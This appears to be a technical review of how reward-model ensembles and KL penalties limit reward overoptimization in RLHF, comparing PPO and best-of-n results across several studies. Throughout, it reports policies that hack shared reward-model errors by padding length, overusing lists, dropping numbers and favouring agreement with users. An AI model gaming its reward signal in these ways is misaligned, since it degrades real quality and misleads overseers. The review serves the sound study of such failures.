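In PPO with the mean rule, the pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models nearly tied the single 3-billion-parameter model on Helpfulness (2.293 against 2.321) and clearly beat it on TL;DR (2.037 against 1.728), where the larger model had narrowly won in best-of-n. The finetune ensemble of 770-million-parameter models scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter model on both tasks, by 0.12 and 0.07 points. A single 770-million-parameter model beat every ensemble of 220-million-parameter models, by a very large margin on TL;DR.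 The single 3-billion-parameter model did best on TL;DR at the lowest β tried, so a lower β might have raised its score.

With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, PPO also did worse than best-of-n. Best-of-64 with a single 220-million-parameter model scored −0.244 on the same evaluator, against −0.397 for PPO at its best β. With the best pretrain ensemble, best-of-64 scored −0.086 and PPO −0.250. With a single 3-billion-parameter model, PPO was far ahead, at 1.728 against 0.585. A reward model too weak to be a good training target still seems to be useful for choosing among ordinary summaries.

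The team ran a third task, in which the policy summarised news articles and the reward models scored each summary on whether it agreed with its source. They swept six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. The ensembles gave relatively small improvements, and pretrain and finetune ensembles barely differed. The team suspects that all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy, writing short summaries, so combining them changed little.

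### How the gap depends on β

The appendix lists every β, so it also shows what an experimenter would have concluded from a single setting. The next table gives the pretrain ensemble's lead over the single model in evaluator points, always using the mean. The lowest β with results for all the methods is 0.01, except for the two smaller sizes on Helpfulness, where it is 0.025.

| Task and reward-model size | Lowest β | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | Each at its own best β |
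|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 1.57 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ensemble and the single reward model are practically tied in every setting at β = 0.3, but the ensemble leads in every setting at the lowest β, by as much as 1.57 points. Tuning β for both methods cuts that lead to a fifth on Helpfulness with 220-million-parameter reward models, and from 0.97 to 0.05 points on TL;DR at the same size. A paper could therefore claim a large benefit or none from the same five reward models, depending on its choice of β. With larger reward models, the choice of β matters less, at least among low values, and most of the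 lead remains after tuning.

Coste and colleagues saw the same pattern in their sweep. Their cautious ensembles matched or beat the single model's average at every KL penalty, and the margins were widest at small penalties.

The methods tie under a strong KL penalty because the policy barely leaves the region where all the reward models agree, so there is little disagreement for an ensemble to use. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this agreement on TL;DR. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most at low β.

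With the smallest models on Helpfulness, the single reward model scored 1.432 at β = 0.1, 1.028 at 0.05 and −0.349 at 0.025, while the pretrain ensemble with the mean scored 1.506, 1.750 and 1.220. Both collapse if β is too low, but the ensemble's collapse begins at a lower β. The ensemble therefore gives a developer who has to guess β, with no reliable judge to tune against, more protection than the last column suggests. The protection is limited, because going one step below each method's best β lowered the score by 0.53 points for the ensemble and 0.40 for the single model.

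Eight of the eighteen entries in the table of best results are at the lowest β with results for that model size. Seven of these are ensembles, and the other is the single 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR. The sweep therefore doesn't bracket the best β for most of the ensembles, although it usually does for the single model. This suggests that the table understates the ensembles' advantage, since their scores might have kept rising at β = 0.005 or below.

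How much further scores might have risen at a lower β varies by task. On Helpfulness at 3 billion parameters, the pretrain ensemble with mean aggregation gained 0.36 points when β fell from 0.05 to 0.025 but only 0.10 more when it fell to 0.01, so its peak was probably close to 0.01. On TL;DR at the same size, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 added 0.37 points for the ensemble and 0.14 for the single model, so the ensemble's lead was still growing at the lowest β tested.

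### One run or many

Coste and colleagues drew their frontier of reward against KL divergence by plotting the policy's gold score and KL divergence over the course of a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in the middle of training may earn less reward than another policy with the same KL divergence, which longer training at a suitable β would find. They therefore trained a policy roughly to convergence for each β and plotted only the end points.

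To illustrate the objection, suppose there are two kinds of prompt, each with two equally likely answers that score 0 and 1. Halfway through training, a policy might always give the better answer to the first kind and be unchanged on the second. Its KL divergence is then 0.69 nats on the first kind and zero on the second, or 0.35 on average, and its average score is 0.75. A policy that spreads the same 0.35 nats evenly gives the better answer 89% of the time to both kinds, and scores 0.89. This even policy is π* for a β of about 0.48, so a long enough run at that β would reach it, while the uneven policy is only an intermediate point in training.

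The objection is sound for the proxy score that PPO maximises, but it is less clear that it matters for true quality. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raises proxy scores but not gold scores at a given KL divergence. If that holds here, plotting a single run understates the proxy frontier but leaves the gold frontier about right.

Plotting only end points has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out early stopping. On TL;DR, the policy trained against a single 220-million-parameter model finished at −1.784 with β = 0.01 and at −0.966 with β = 0.5, where the penalty kept it close to the reference. All the runs started from the same reference policy, so the β = 0.01 run almost certainly had earlier checkpoints better than its last one. The fairest frontier would take the best checkpoint at each KL divergence from all the runs, but neither paper reports one.

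The KL values in the two papers may not be on the same scale either. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging the log-ratio L = log(π/π_ref) directly gives a noisy estimate that can come out negative, so for PPO they average L²/2 instead. For small changes the two agree. The average of e^(−L) under π equals 1, because it simply adds up the reference policy's probabilities, and expanding the exponential gives

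1 − E[L] + ½E[L²] ≈ 1, and so E[L] ≈ ½E[L²].

For large changes, the terms left out of the expansion matter. If L is about 10 for nearly every response, the true divergence is about 10 nats but the estimate is about 50. The team's plots stop at an estimate of 150, which means an average L² of 300. If they applied the formula to whole responses, the true divergence there can't exceed √300, or about 17 nats. If they applied it to each token and summed the results, that limit doesn't hold and the estimate may be closer to the truth. Comparing methods within these plots is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to apply a KL limit from them to another experiment.

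### A judge trained on other data

The T5 evaluator that produced these scores was trained on the same data as the reward models and isn't much more accurate. On held-out comparisons for Helpfulness, it was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. On TL;DR, the figures were 79.5% and 71.4%.

According to this evaluator, PPO against pretrain ensembles hardly ever led to overoptimization. The reward fell at low β only when the ensemble's members were the smallest models. Finetune ensembles led to overoptimization much more often, and single models did so most often. Eisenstein and colleagues call their conclusions about eliminating overoptimization more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein's group used human labels and trained for nearly seven times as many steps at a higher learning rate, and the longer, faster training probably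 gave their policies more opportunity to find errors that the members share. However, a step may not be the same amount of training in both experiments.

As a check, the team asked PaLM 2 to choose between a response from the trained policy and one from the reference policy. They showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority. Earlier work found that this method agrees well with human raters. As in best-of-n, they ran this check only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

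The ensembles also did better when PaLM 2 was the evaluator. Pretrain ensembles achieved equal or better win rates at a lower KL divergence, and the difference was largest on Helpfulness. But the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluation, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the reference.

If the 3-billion-parameter ensembles' win rates with PaLM 2 were already falling at high KL divergence, the best β for actual quality may be higher than 0.01 and well inside the grid. The T5 evaluator's scores for these ensembles were still improving at β = 0.01, the edge of the grid, which made the sweep seem to stop too soon. The methods perform more similarly at higher β, so a stricter evaluator could also shrink the gaps in the table of best results. However, the PaLM 2 win rates are measured against the reference policy, so they don't show by how much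 one trained policy beats another.

### The penalty and the ensembles side by side

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports one of the few experiments with more recent models that compare a KL-penalised single reward model with several ensembles. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. The gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons to train the proxies. The baselines were PPO with no penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, and ensembles of four reward models using worst-case scoring or mean-minus-variance. The experiment also included a constrained version of PPO designed to keep the proxy score at a chosen threshold.

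The paper's proposed method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward model's training data. If the policy writes a token that this output gives a probability below one in 10,000, BSPO sets PPO's value estimate at that point to −15, which is lower than any normal value. Other tokens keep their usual value.

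At all three sizes, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest, while most of the baselines, including the ensembles, overoptimized. This is evidence that ensembles of four finetuned members don't prevent overoptimization on their own, but it does little to settle how they compare with a tuned penalty, because the main comparison doesn't sweep β. The paper writes the penalised baseline's coefficient as a symbol and doesn't list its value among the settings for the main experiments. A separate experiment tries several KL coefficients, but compares them only with BSPO.

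The ensembles may have been at a disadvantage too. The paper mentions no KL penalty when it describes them, and Coste and colleagues had found that cautious ensembles overoptimize without one but not at β = 0.01. If the ensembles ran without a penalty, their failure here repeats that earlier result and doesn't show how they would have done with a small β.

To set the threshold for the constrained baseline, the team ran PPO several times without a penalty, found the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, and chose the most conservative value. The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. A policy can therefore get better or worse while its proxy score stays the same, so a developer who stops training at a fixed proxy score, or tries to hold it there, can't assume that quality has settled.

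In another test, closer to real use, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the results. They compared policies at two points in training and converted the win rates into Elo ratings. The starting policy was rated 1178.

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, single reward model | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO, worst-case ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
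| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

The single-model policy improved slightly and then became worse than the model it started from, while the ensemble's policy stayed better than that starting model. The ensemble's policy beat the single model's 54.0% of the time at step 158 and 52.8% at step 79, the better checkpoint for both. Stopping early therefore reduces an already small lead, and if the test used 250 prompts, the standard error of each win rate would be about three points. This test had no KL-penalised arm, so the single model had neither of the restraints that a developer would normally give it.

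## Why a shared pretrained model limits the gain

In most of the best-of-n and PPO experiments, pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles, and neither kind stopped overoptimization completely. Shared errors would explain both results. Averaging reduces errors that differ between members, and a cautious scoring rule catches errors that make the members disagree, but neither method corrects an error that every member makes.

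### How much error averaging leaves

Suppose a member's score for a response is the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part common to all the members, with variance ρσ², and a part particular to one member, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging k members leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the particular part by k, so the error of the mean has variance

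σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k).

Averaging five members leaves 84% of the error variance if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.8, and 44% if ρ = 0.3. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by 8% at ρ = 0.8 and by 34% at ρ = 0.3.

| Correlation between members' errors | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 33.5% | 30% |
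| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Extra members therefore help little once the common part dominates. At ρ = 0.8, going from five members to twenty takes four times the compute and removes another three percentage points of variance. The formula also implies that k members reduce the error as much as k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent reward models would. This number is the ensemble's effective size. Five members have an effective size of 1.2 at ρ = 0.8 and 2.3 at ρ = 0.3.

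### Correlated errors under selection

Variance describes the errors on ordinary responses, whereas best-of-n picks the highest score and so favours responses with large errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how far the mean of an ensemble can overrate the response it picks. They assume that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt, the ensemble overrates its choice by no more than the largest error among the n candidates. For any t > 0, exp(t × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over the candidates, and the average of that sum is at most n · exp(t²v/2), where v is the variance of the mean's error. Taking logarithms bounds the average of the largest error by (log n)/t + tv/2. The best choice of t turns this into

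√(2v · log n).

On average, the true quality of the chosen response falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. Because v multiplies log n, reducing the variance has the same effect on the bound as reducing n. An ensemble of five members with ρ = 0.8 choosing among 64 responses has the same bound as a single reward model choosing among 33. With ρ = 0.3, the equivalent is about 6. These comparisons are between upper bounds, and Afrin and Shihab show that the bound is close only for the largest of a set of independent, normally distributed errors.

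The proof also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, provided the errors on each new candidate stay equally well behaved given all earlier results. Afrin and Shihab say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble, so the guarantee doesn't cover PPO.

Their second result is that, if the members' scores have a common zero point, the average variance among the scores is σ²(1−ρ)(k−1)/k, which is the part of σ² that averaging removes. With five members and ρ = 0.8, this disagreement is 0.16σ² and the mean has an error variance of 0.84σ². At ρ = 0.3, the disagreement is 0.56σ² and the error variance is 0.44σ². So among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the least disagreement has the most error left in its mean. When disagreement is low, a cautious rule that penalises it also has little effect.

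No rule that uses only the members' scores can detect an error they all share. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount h and every member's error were lower by h, all the scores would be the same. When five members all score response C at about 4.0, as in the earlier example, C may be excellent, or all five may overrate it by the same amount. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a human rating or the result of an exact checker.

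Afrin and Shihab also measured how correlated the errors of real reward models are. Their largest panel in this test had four models, two built on DeBERTa (a language model from Microsoft), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models wrote the responses, and a Llama-based reward model outside the panel stood in for true quality. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, corresponding to ρ between 0.5 and 0.6. In best-of-32, replacing a single model with all four cut the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

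The figure of 1.5 depends on the model used as a stand-in for quality. If that model makes independent errors, they affect the comparison with every ensemble member and so look like errors the members share. For example, a true ρ of 0.3 would measure as 0.53 if the variance of the stand-in's errors were half of σ². If the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the measured ρ is too low because those mistakes don't show up in the comparison.

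A further test used 120 school maths problems with exact answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct on 44 of them. The mean of five reward models picked a correct answer on 12 problems, worst-case scoring on 13, and the single model that had done best on other problems on 9. With so few problems, these differences are within the noise. Compared with the average result of its five members used singly, the ensemble gained 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble mean still failed to pick a correct answer on 32 of the 44 problems that had one.

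### Reward models that look alike on held-out data

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, five from each of five pretrained models, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points.

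The reward models agreed much less when each had to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining seeds and 1.6% by chance. With 220-million-parameter models, the rates were 59% and 30%, so the smaller models were especially alike when they shared a pretrained model. On Helpfulness, with 32 responses and 3-billion-parameter models, the rates were 47% with the same seed and 34% with different seeds.

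Two models can pick different summaries that are equally good, so the team also checked how other reward models scored each model's choices. On TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, a random summary scored 0.67 on average, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that picked it. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that choice 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 2.35. Scoring with differently pretrained models therefore revealed 0.53 points of overrating, while scoring with models that shared a pretraining seed revealed only 0.25, or 47% as much. At the two smaller model sizes, the shared-seed models revealed less than 30% as much.

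These scores also allow a rough estimate of ρ. The apparent gain from selection was about 89% as large when scored by another model with the same pretraining, and about 76% as large when scored by a differently pretrained one, with hardly any change between n = 2 and n = 64. If the scores are roughly normal, these percentages are the correlations between members' scores. Part of each correlation exists because all the members' scores partly reflect true quality. If true quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the errors have a correlation of about 0.77 within a finetune ensemble and 0.52 within a pretrain ensemble, and averaging five members leaves 82% and 61% of a single model's error variance, respectively. The one-half share is arbitrary, and a larger one would lower both error correlations.

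Agreement between reward models about rankings fell during reinforcement learning and was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds. But the policy in that experiment trained against one reward model, so it learned partly to exploit errors that the others don't make. A policy trained against the whole ensemble gains less from such errors, and the errors it can still exploit are increasingly ones the ensemble's members share.

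### Hacks that pretrain ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for these shared errors by reading the outputs of trained policies and measuring the changes they noticed. They trained policies against the mean reward of pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and compared these with policies trained against each member alone.

On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest run of characters they shared with the original post. The labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the trained policy went far beyond anything in the comparisons. On the news task,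 which rewarded only consistency with the article, summaries became shorter and quickly stopped including numbers, which removed the risk of getting one wrong.

The length result also affects how much weight to put on the PPO sweep. The summaries that doubled in length came from training on the mean at β = 0.01, the setting that the larger evaluator scored highest for that reward-model size. Some of the extra length may be a real improvement, since labellers preferred slightly longer summaries, but an evaluator trained on the same comparisons can't measure how much.

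A cautious rule might have limited the lists, because two of the five members did not push their own policies to 50%. The published measurements cover only the mean, so this remains untested. Caution would not help much with length. Suppose that five members all reward extra words but learn slightly different slopes from summaries of ordinary length, giving 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per word. For a summary with 100 extra words, the mean adds 10 points, worst-case scoring adds 8 and mean-minus-variance with λ = 0.5 adds 9. Worst-case scoring keeps rising with length, and mean-minus-variance starts to fall only after 500 extra words.

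Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy far from that data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Errors from the pretrained model and errors from the labels

Researchers suspected before these experiments that sharing a pretrained model makes reward models too alike. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble from one small version of DeepMind's Gopher language model. They gave each member a new final layer and trained it on its own random half of the comparisons. They hoped to use disagreement between members to decide which comparisons were worth paying people to label. They used the ensemble to choose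 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, but the reward model trained on these was no better than one trained on 4,096 chosen at random.

That failure could mean that all the comparisons were about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving tested the disagreement itself. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predicted preferences as the truth, and trained an ensemble on a smaller set of labels drawn from them. This let them measure the ensemble's error on every pair exactly. Disagreement between the members was a poor guide to the error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that a summary given a 70% chance of being preferred was preferred about 70% of the time. Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation modestly. These tests used ordinary summaries, not ones from a policy optimised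 against the ensemble.

Gleave and Irving conjectured that a reward model has to stay close to its pretrained model to learn from few comparisons, but that staying close makes the ensemble's members similar. They suggested pretraining several smaller models, a design that Eisenstein and colleagues later tested as the pretrain ensemble.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe some of these inherited errors in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama and Gemma language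 models show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words before any reward training.

The team then trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. Runs with more data ended closer together, and it took about 100,000 comparisons for the Llama–Gemma gap to become small. Even with that many, a gap remained between a Qwen-based model and the other two. By comparison, Coste and colleagues trained their ensembles on 46,000 prompts. An ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned from one Gemma model would therefore probably share most of Gemma's bias, and its members would not disagree about it.

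Ensemble members also share errors because they learn from the same labels. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under several assumptions, what labellers really value can be separated from incidental features that influence their choices if different labellers are swayed by different incidental features. But a feature that sways every labeller can't be told apart from a real reason for preferring a response. For instance, if all the labellers slightly overrate long summaries, pretraining more models won't help, because each will learn the same bias from the comparisons.

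The labels are a less likely explanation for the lists on Helpfulness, because preferred and rejected responses contained lists equally often. But even the members of a pretrain ensemble share an architecture, a text corpus and a training method, and any of these could make them extrapolate similarly.

### Members from different model families

Many capable pretrained models are now available to download, so an obvious next step is to build the ensemble members on different model families. Some evidence suggests that this would help. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would score "freedom" and "love" differently. In *BaseReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for images and text, adding a text-only model built on Qwen to an ensemble raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. That model also had its own specialised training set, so the gain may not be due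 entirely to the different family.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, and found some biases that differed between models and others that all five shared. The older DeBERTa model preferred wordy answers, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An ensemble that mixed the two kinds of model could cancel some of this length bias. But all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt, and adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers cut accuracy by 22.6% on average.

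All five reward models also rewarded agreement with the user. On questions a model could otherwise get right, it gave the user's wrong suggestion the higher score between 24% and 63% of the time. Two of the models, built by different developers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had rates of 31% and 58%. Ensemble members that differ in both training data and model family should therefore have less in common than members that differ only in family.

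*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models in general and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models have more correlated errors, even when different companies built them, which is discouraging because a developer would want accurate members. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and finds an error correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By the formula above, five models from one family would leave 74% of the error variance and five from different families would leave 62%, so using different families helps, but only a little. *Hidden Clones* estimates that its 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

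Mixing model families can also mean mixing strong members with weak ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These studies measure accuracy or correlation on fixed questions, and a policy optimized for high scores may reach errors that don't appear on those questions. Afrin and Shihab's results don't establish whether mixing families helps under selection either, because both two-member panels in their multi-family test contained only DeBERTa models.

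Developers can also correct each reward model for shared errors they can identify. Fein and colleagues compare a model's internal activations on, for example, hedged and direct versions of the same answers, take the average difference as a direction, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. This reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position without much loss of accuracy elsewhere. On maths problems with 64 answers each, removing the length direction raised average best-of-n accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing that bias also removed useful signal.

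### What the KL penalty does when every member agrees

The KL penalty does not depend on the reward models disagreeing, so it can restrain the policy where an ensemble sees nothing wrong. Take response C, which is bad but has a mean score of 4.0, and response A, which is decent and has a mean score of 2.0. Suppose that the reference policy writes C with a probability of 0.0001 and A with a probability of 0.9. The optimal policy π* then has odds of C to A equal to

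(0.0001 / 0.9) · exp(2/β).

Worst-case scoring gives C 3.9 and A 1.8, which widens the gap between them to 2.1 points and so increases the odds of C.

| β | Odds of C to A, mean | Odds of C to A, worst-case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | about 54,000 | about 147,000 |

At β = 0.5 the penalty keeps C very rare, even though all five members score it higher. At β = 0.1 the policy almost always produces C. The two responses are equally likely at a β of about 0.22, and small changes in β near that value greatly change their probabilities.

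Most of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles scored best at low β values, between 0.01 and 0.05. At these values, the KL penalty is far too weak to keep the optimal policy from exploiting a two-point reward error in a rare response such as C. In practice, PPO may never find C, because it learns only from responses the policy generates, and the reference policy generates C only once in 10,000 attempts. But the lower β that suits many ensembles also weakens the protection against errors their members share.

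The penalty is weaker still against an error in a common kind of response. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, as in the preference data, then an average advantage of 0.12 points for lists would raise their share to 50% at β = 0.05, but only to about 10% at β = 0.5. The policy that wrote lists in half of its answers was trained at β = 0.05, so a very small shared preference for lists could account for the result.

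The KL penalty also does not correct biases that the reference policy already has. Christian and colleagues observe that reward models inherit their biases from the same kind of pretraining, so regularization addresses only half of the problem. If the policy and the reward models come from the same pretrained model, the reward favours the inherited bias and the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that already has it.

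The penalty also blocks good responses that are unusual. If C were an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely writes, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem, the scores and probabilities would not change, and β = 0.5 would keep the policy from learning it. Gleave and Irving expected this to matter most for tasks very different from the text a model saw in pretraining.

An ensemble can filter out bad responses that at least one member scores low. The remaining high-scoring, unusual responses are then better on average, so a developer can lower the KL penalty β and let the policy learn more of the good ones. How far the developer can lower β depends on how many bad responses every member scores high, and the developer needs a judge from outside the ensemble to measure that.

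## Which reported gains rest on a fixed or untuned penalty

Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tried several values of β for the single reward model as well as for the ensembles. Most other papers that report gains from ensembles compare the methods at one value of β or don't give the value.

Eisenstein and colleagues found in their sweep that a large gain at one β may persist or almost vanish after tuning. A gain over an untuned baseline is therefore unproven, but it may still be real.

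The table below compares seven studies that used PPO. Six have come up already. The other is by Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, most of whom worked at ByteDance. Their method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from one reward model instead of several. (The LoRA ensembles came from a different Zhang, with Chen and colleagues.)

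"Swept, still ahead" means the team varied the single model's β and the ensemble led when each method used its best value. "Ahead at a fixed β" means the single model had only one β value. "Cannot be told" means the β is missing. Sizes are parameter counts, with reward models before the slash and policies after it.

| Study | Single model's β | Extra settings in the new method | Judge | Sizes | Claimed gain | Verdict |
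|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Best of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, averaged over five models | Variance weight λ | Gold model, 7B | 7M to 1.3B / 1.4B | Win rates of 58% to 63% for the cautious rules | Swept, still ahead |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Best of five to seven values | Choice of scoring rule | Larger T5 model, plus PaLM 2 for the largest size | 220M to 3B / 770M and a small PaLM 2 | 0.04 to 0.70 points | Swept, still ahead |
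| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 0.02, no sweep reported | None for the mean, one for the cautious rule | GPT-4 | 7B / 7B | Higher win rates, in plots | Ahead at a fixed β |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 0.2, chosen to match the new method's KL | None besides its own β of 0.05 | Reward model built on an 8B Llama | Ten heads on a 2B model / GPT-2 | 5% of policies worse than the reference, against 29%; same mean reward | Ahead at a fixed β |
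| Zhai and colleagues | Not stated | Uncertainty weight and diversity weight, values not stated | Gold models, 6B and 3B | 350M and 7B / 1.3B and 7B | Higher gold reward, in plots | Cannot be told |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Not stated | None | Gold model, 6.7B | 1.3B / 1.3B | Less overoptimization than one model, in plots | Cannot be told |
| Zhang, Ton and colleagues | No value in the main text | Width of the confidence range, reference responses | GPT-4 and human labellers | 7B / 7B | Net lead over PPO of 11 and 57 points | Cannot be told |

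### A lead at one value of β

Zhang, Chen and colleagues list a single KL coefficient for PPO, 0.02. They trained policies against three-member ensembles, five times for each design, and evaluated them every 100 steps. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of a GPT-3 baseline. They found that win rates were consistently higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model.

An ensemble that leads at every checkpoint also leads when each method keeps its best checkpoint, so stopping the single-model run early would not remove the ensemble's lead. If the KL penalty acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, tuning β would not remove it either.

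The size of the lead is less certain, because a β of 0.02 is probably a slightly stricter penalty for an ensemble than for one model. If half of the variance in a model's scores is specific to that model, averaging three models leaves two thirds of the variance, or 82% of the standard deviation. A β of 0.02 then restrains the ensemble's policy as much as about 0.024 would restrain the single model's. This difference hardly matters with a strong reward model but might matter with a weak one.

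The team also tried mean-minus-standard-deviation scoring with several weights, but it did no better than the plain mean. The main results use the mean, which has no weight to tune, so extra tuning can't explain the ensembles' lead.

The way the team used its data might explain part of the lead, at least for the LoRA ensemble, which did best in PPO. That ensemble trained first on comparisons with noisy labels and then on human comparisons, while the other reward models trained on both sets together. Finishing on the human labels could improve a reward model even without an ensemble, and training a single adapter in the same two stages would have tested this.

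The results on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, are harder to use. They come only from the policies with the most training steps, so they leave out early stopping. The LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12, the ensemble of heads on a shared encoder 4.20 ± 0.10, and an "ensemble of single" reward models 4.16 ± 0.14. The team didn't have the memory to run that last ensemble in PPO, so its row may be a mislabelled single-model baseline. If so, and if the ranges are standard errors, the LoRA ensemble's lead of 0.19 over a single model is about one standard error of the difference.

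The best-of-n experiments in the same paper have no β to tune. The team tested n = 50, 100 and 200, a KL divergence of about 2.9 to 4.3 nats, with ten seeds per method. The ensembles also did better here, although n = 200 may be too small to show where performance with a single reward model peaks.

### A match at one KL divergence

Banerjee and colleagues set their baseline more carefully than most. Their method scales the KL penalty by the ensemble's variance, so they set β to 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for their own method, which kept both policies at a similar KL divergence from the reference. The variance among their ten heads averaged a little over 4 on benchmark answers, so their method's average penalty was about 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per nat, close to that of ordinary PPO, but it was higher where the heads disagreed more.

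Each method was used to train 80 GPT-2 policies. The average reward was 0.34 for the variance-aware policies and 0.31 for ordinary PPO, a difference within the noise. The variance-aware policies were more reliable, with a variance in reward across policies of 0.012, compared with 0.076 for PPO. Only 5% of them were worse than the reference, compared with 29% for PPO. The smaller spread accounts for almost all of the difference between these percentages. If the rewards are roughly normal, a reference score of about 0.16 reproduces both.

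A sweep of β might matter less for this claim than for a claim about average reward. If a larger β shrinks every policy's change in reward by the same proportion, a policy that was worse than the reference stays worse, but by less. The team's theorem has the same property, because the probability of ending up below the reference depends on the true rewards and the reward model's variance, not on the size of the permitted change. But real policies behave this way only near the reference. An overoptimized policy may have been better than the reference earlier in its run, and a larger β could have kept it there.

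The experiment also differs from the theorem, which considers reward models with newly drawn errors each time. All the GPT-2 policies trained against the same ten heads, so the heads' errors were identical in every run. The spread between policies must have come from other sources, such as the sampling of responses. That sampling was unusually noisy, with a temperature of 1.5 (which makes unlikely words more common) and responses of at most 32 tokens.

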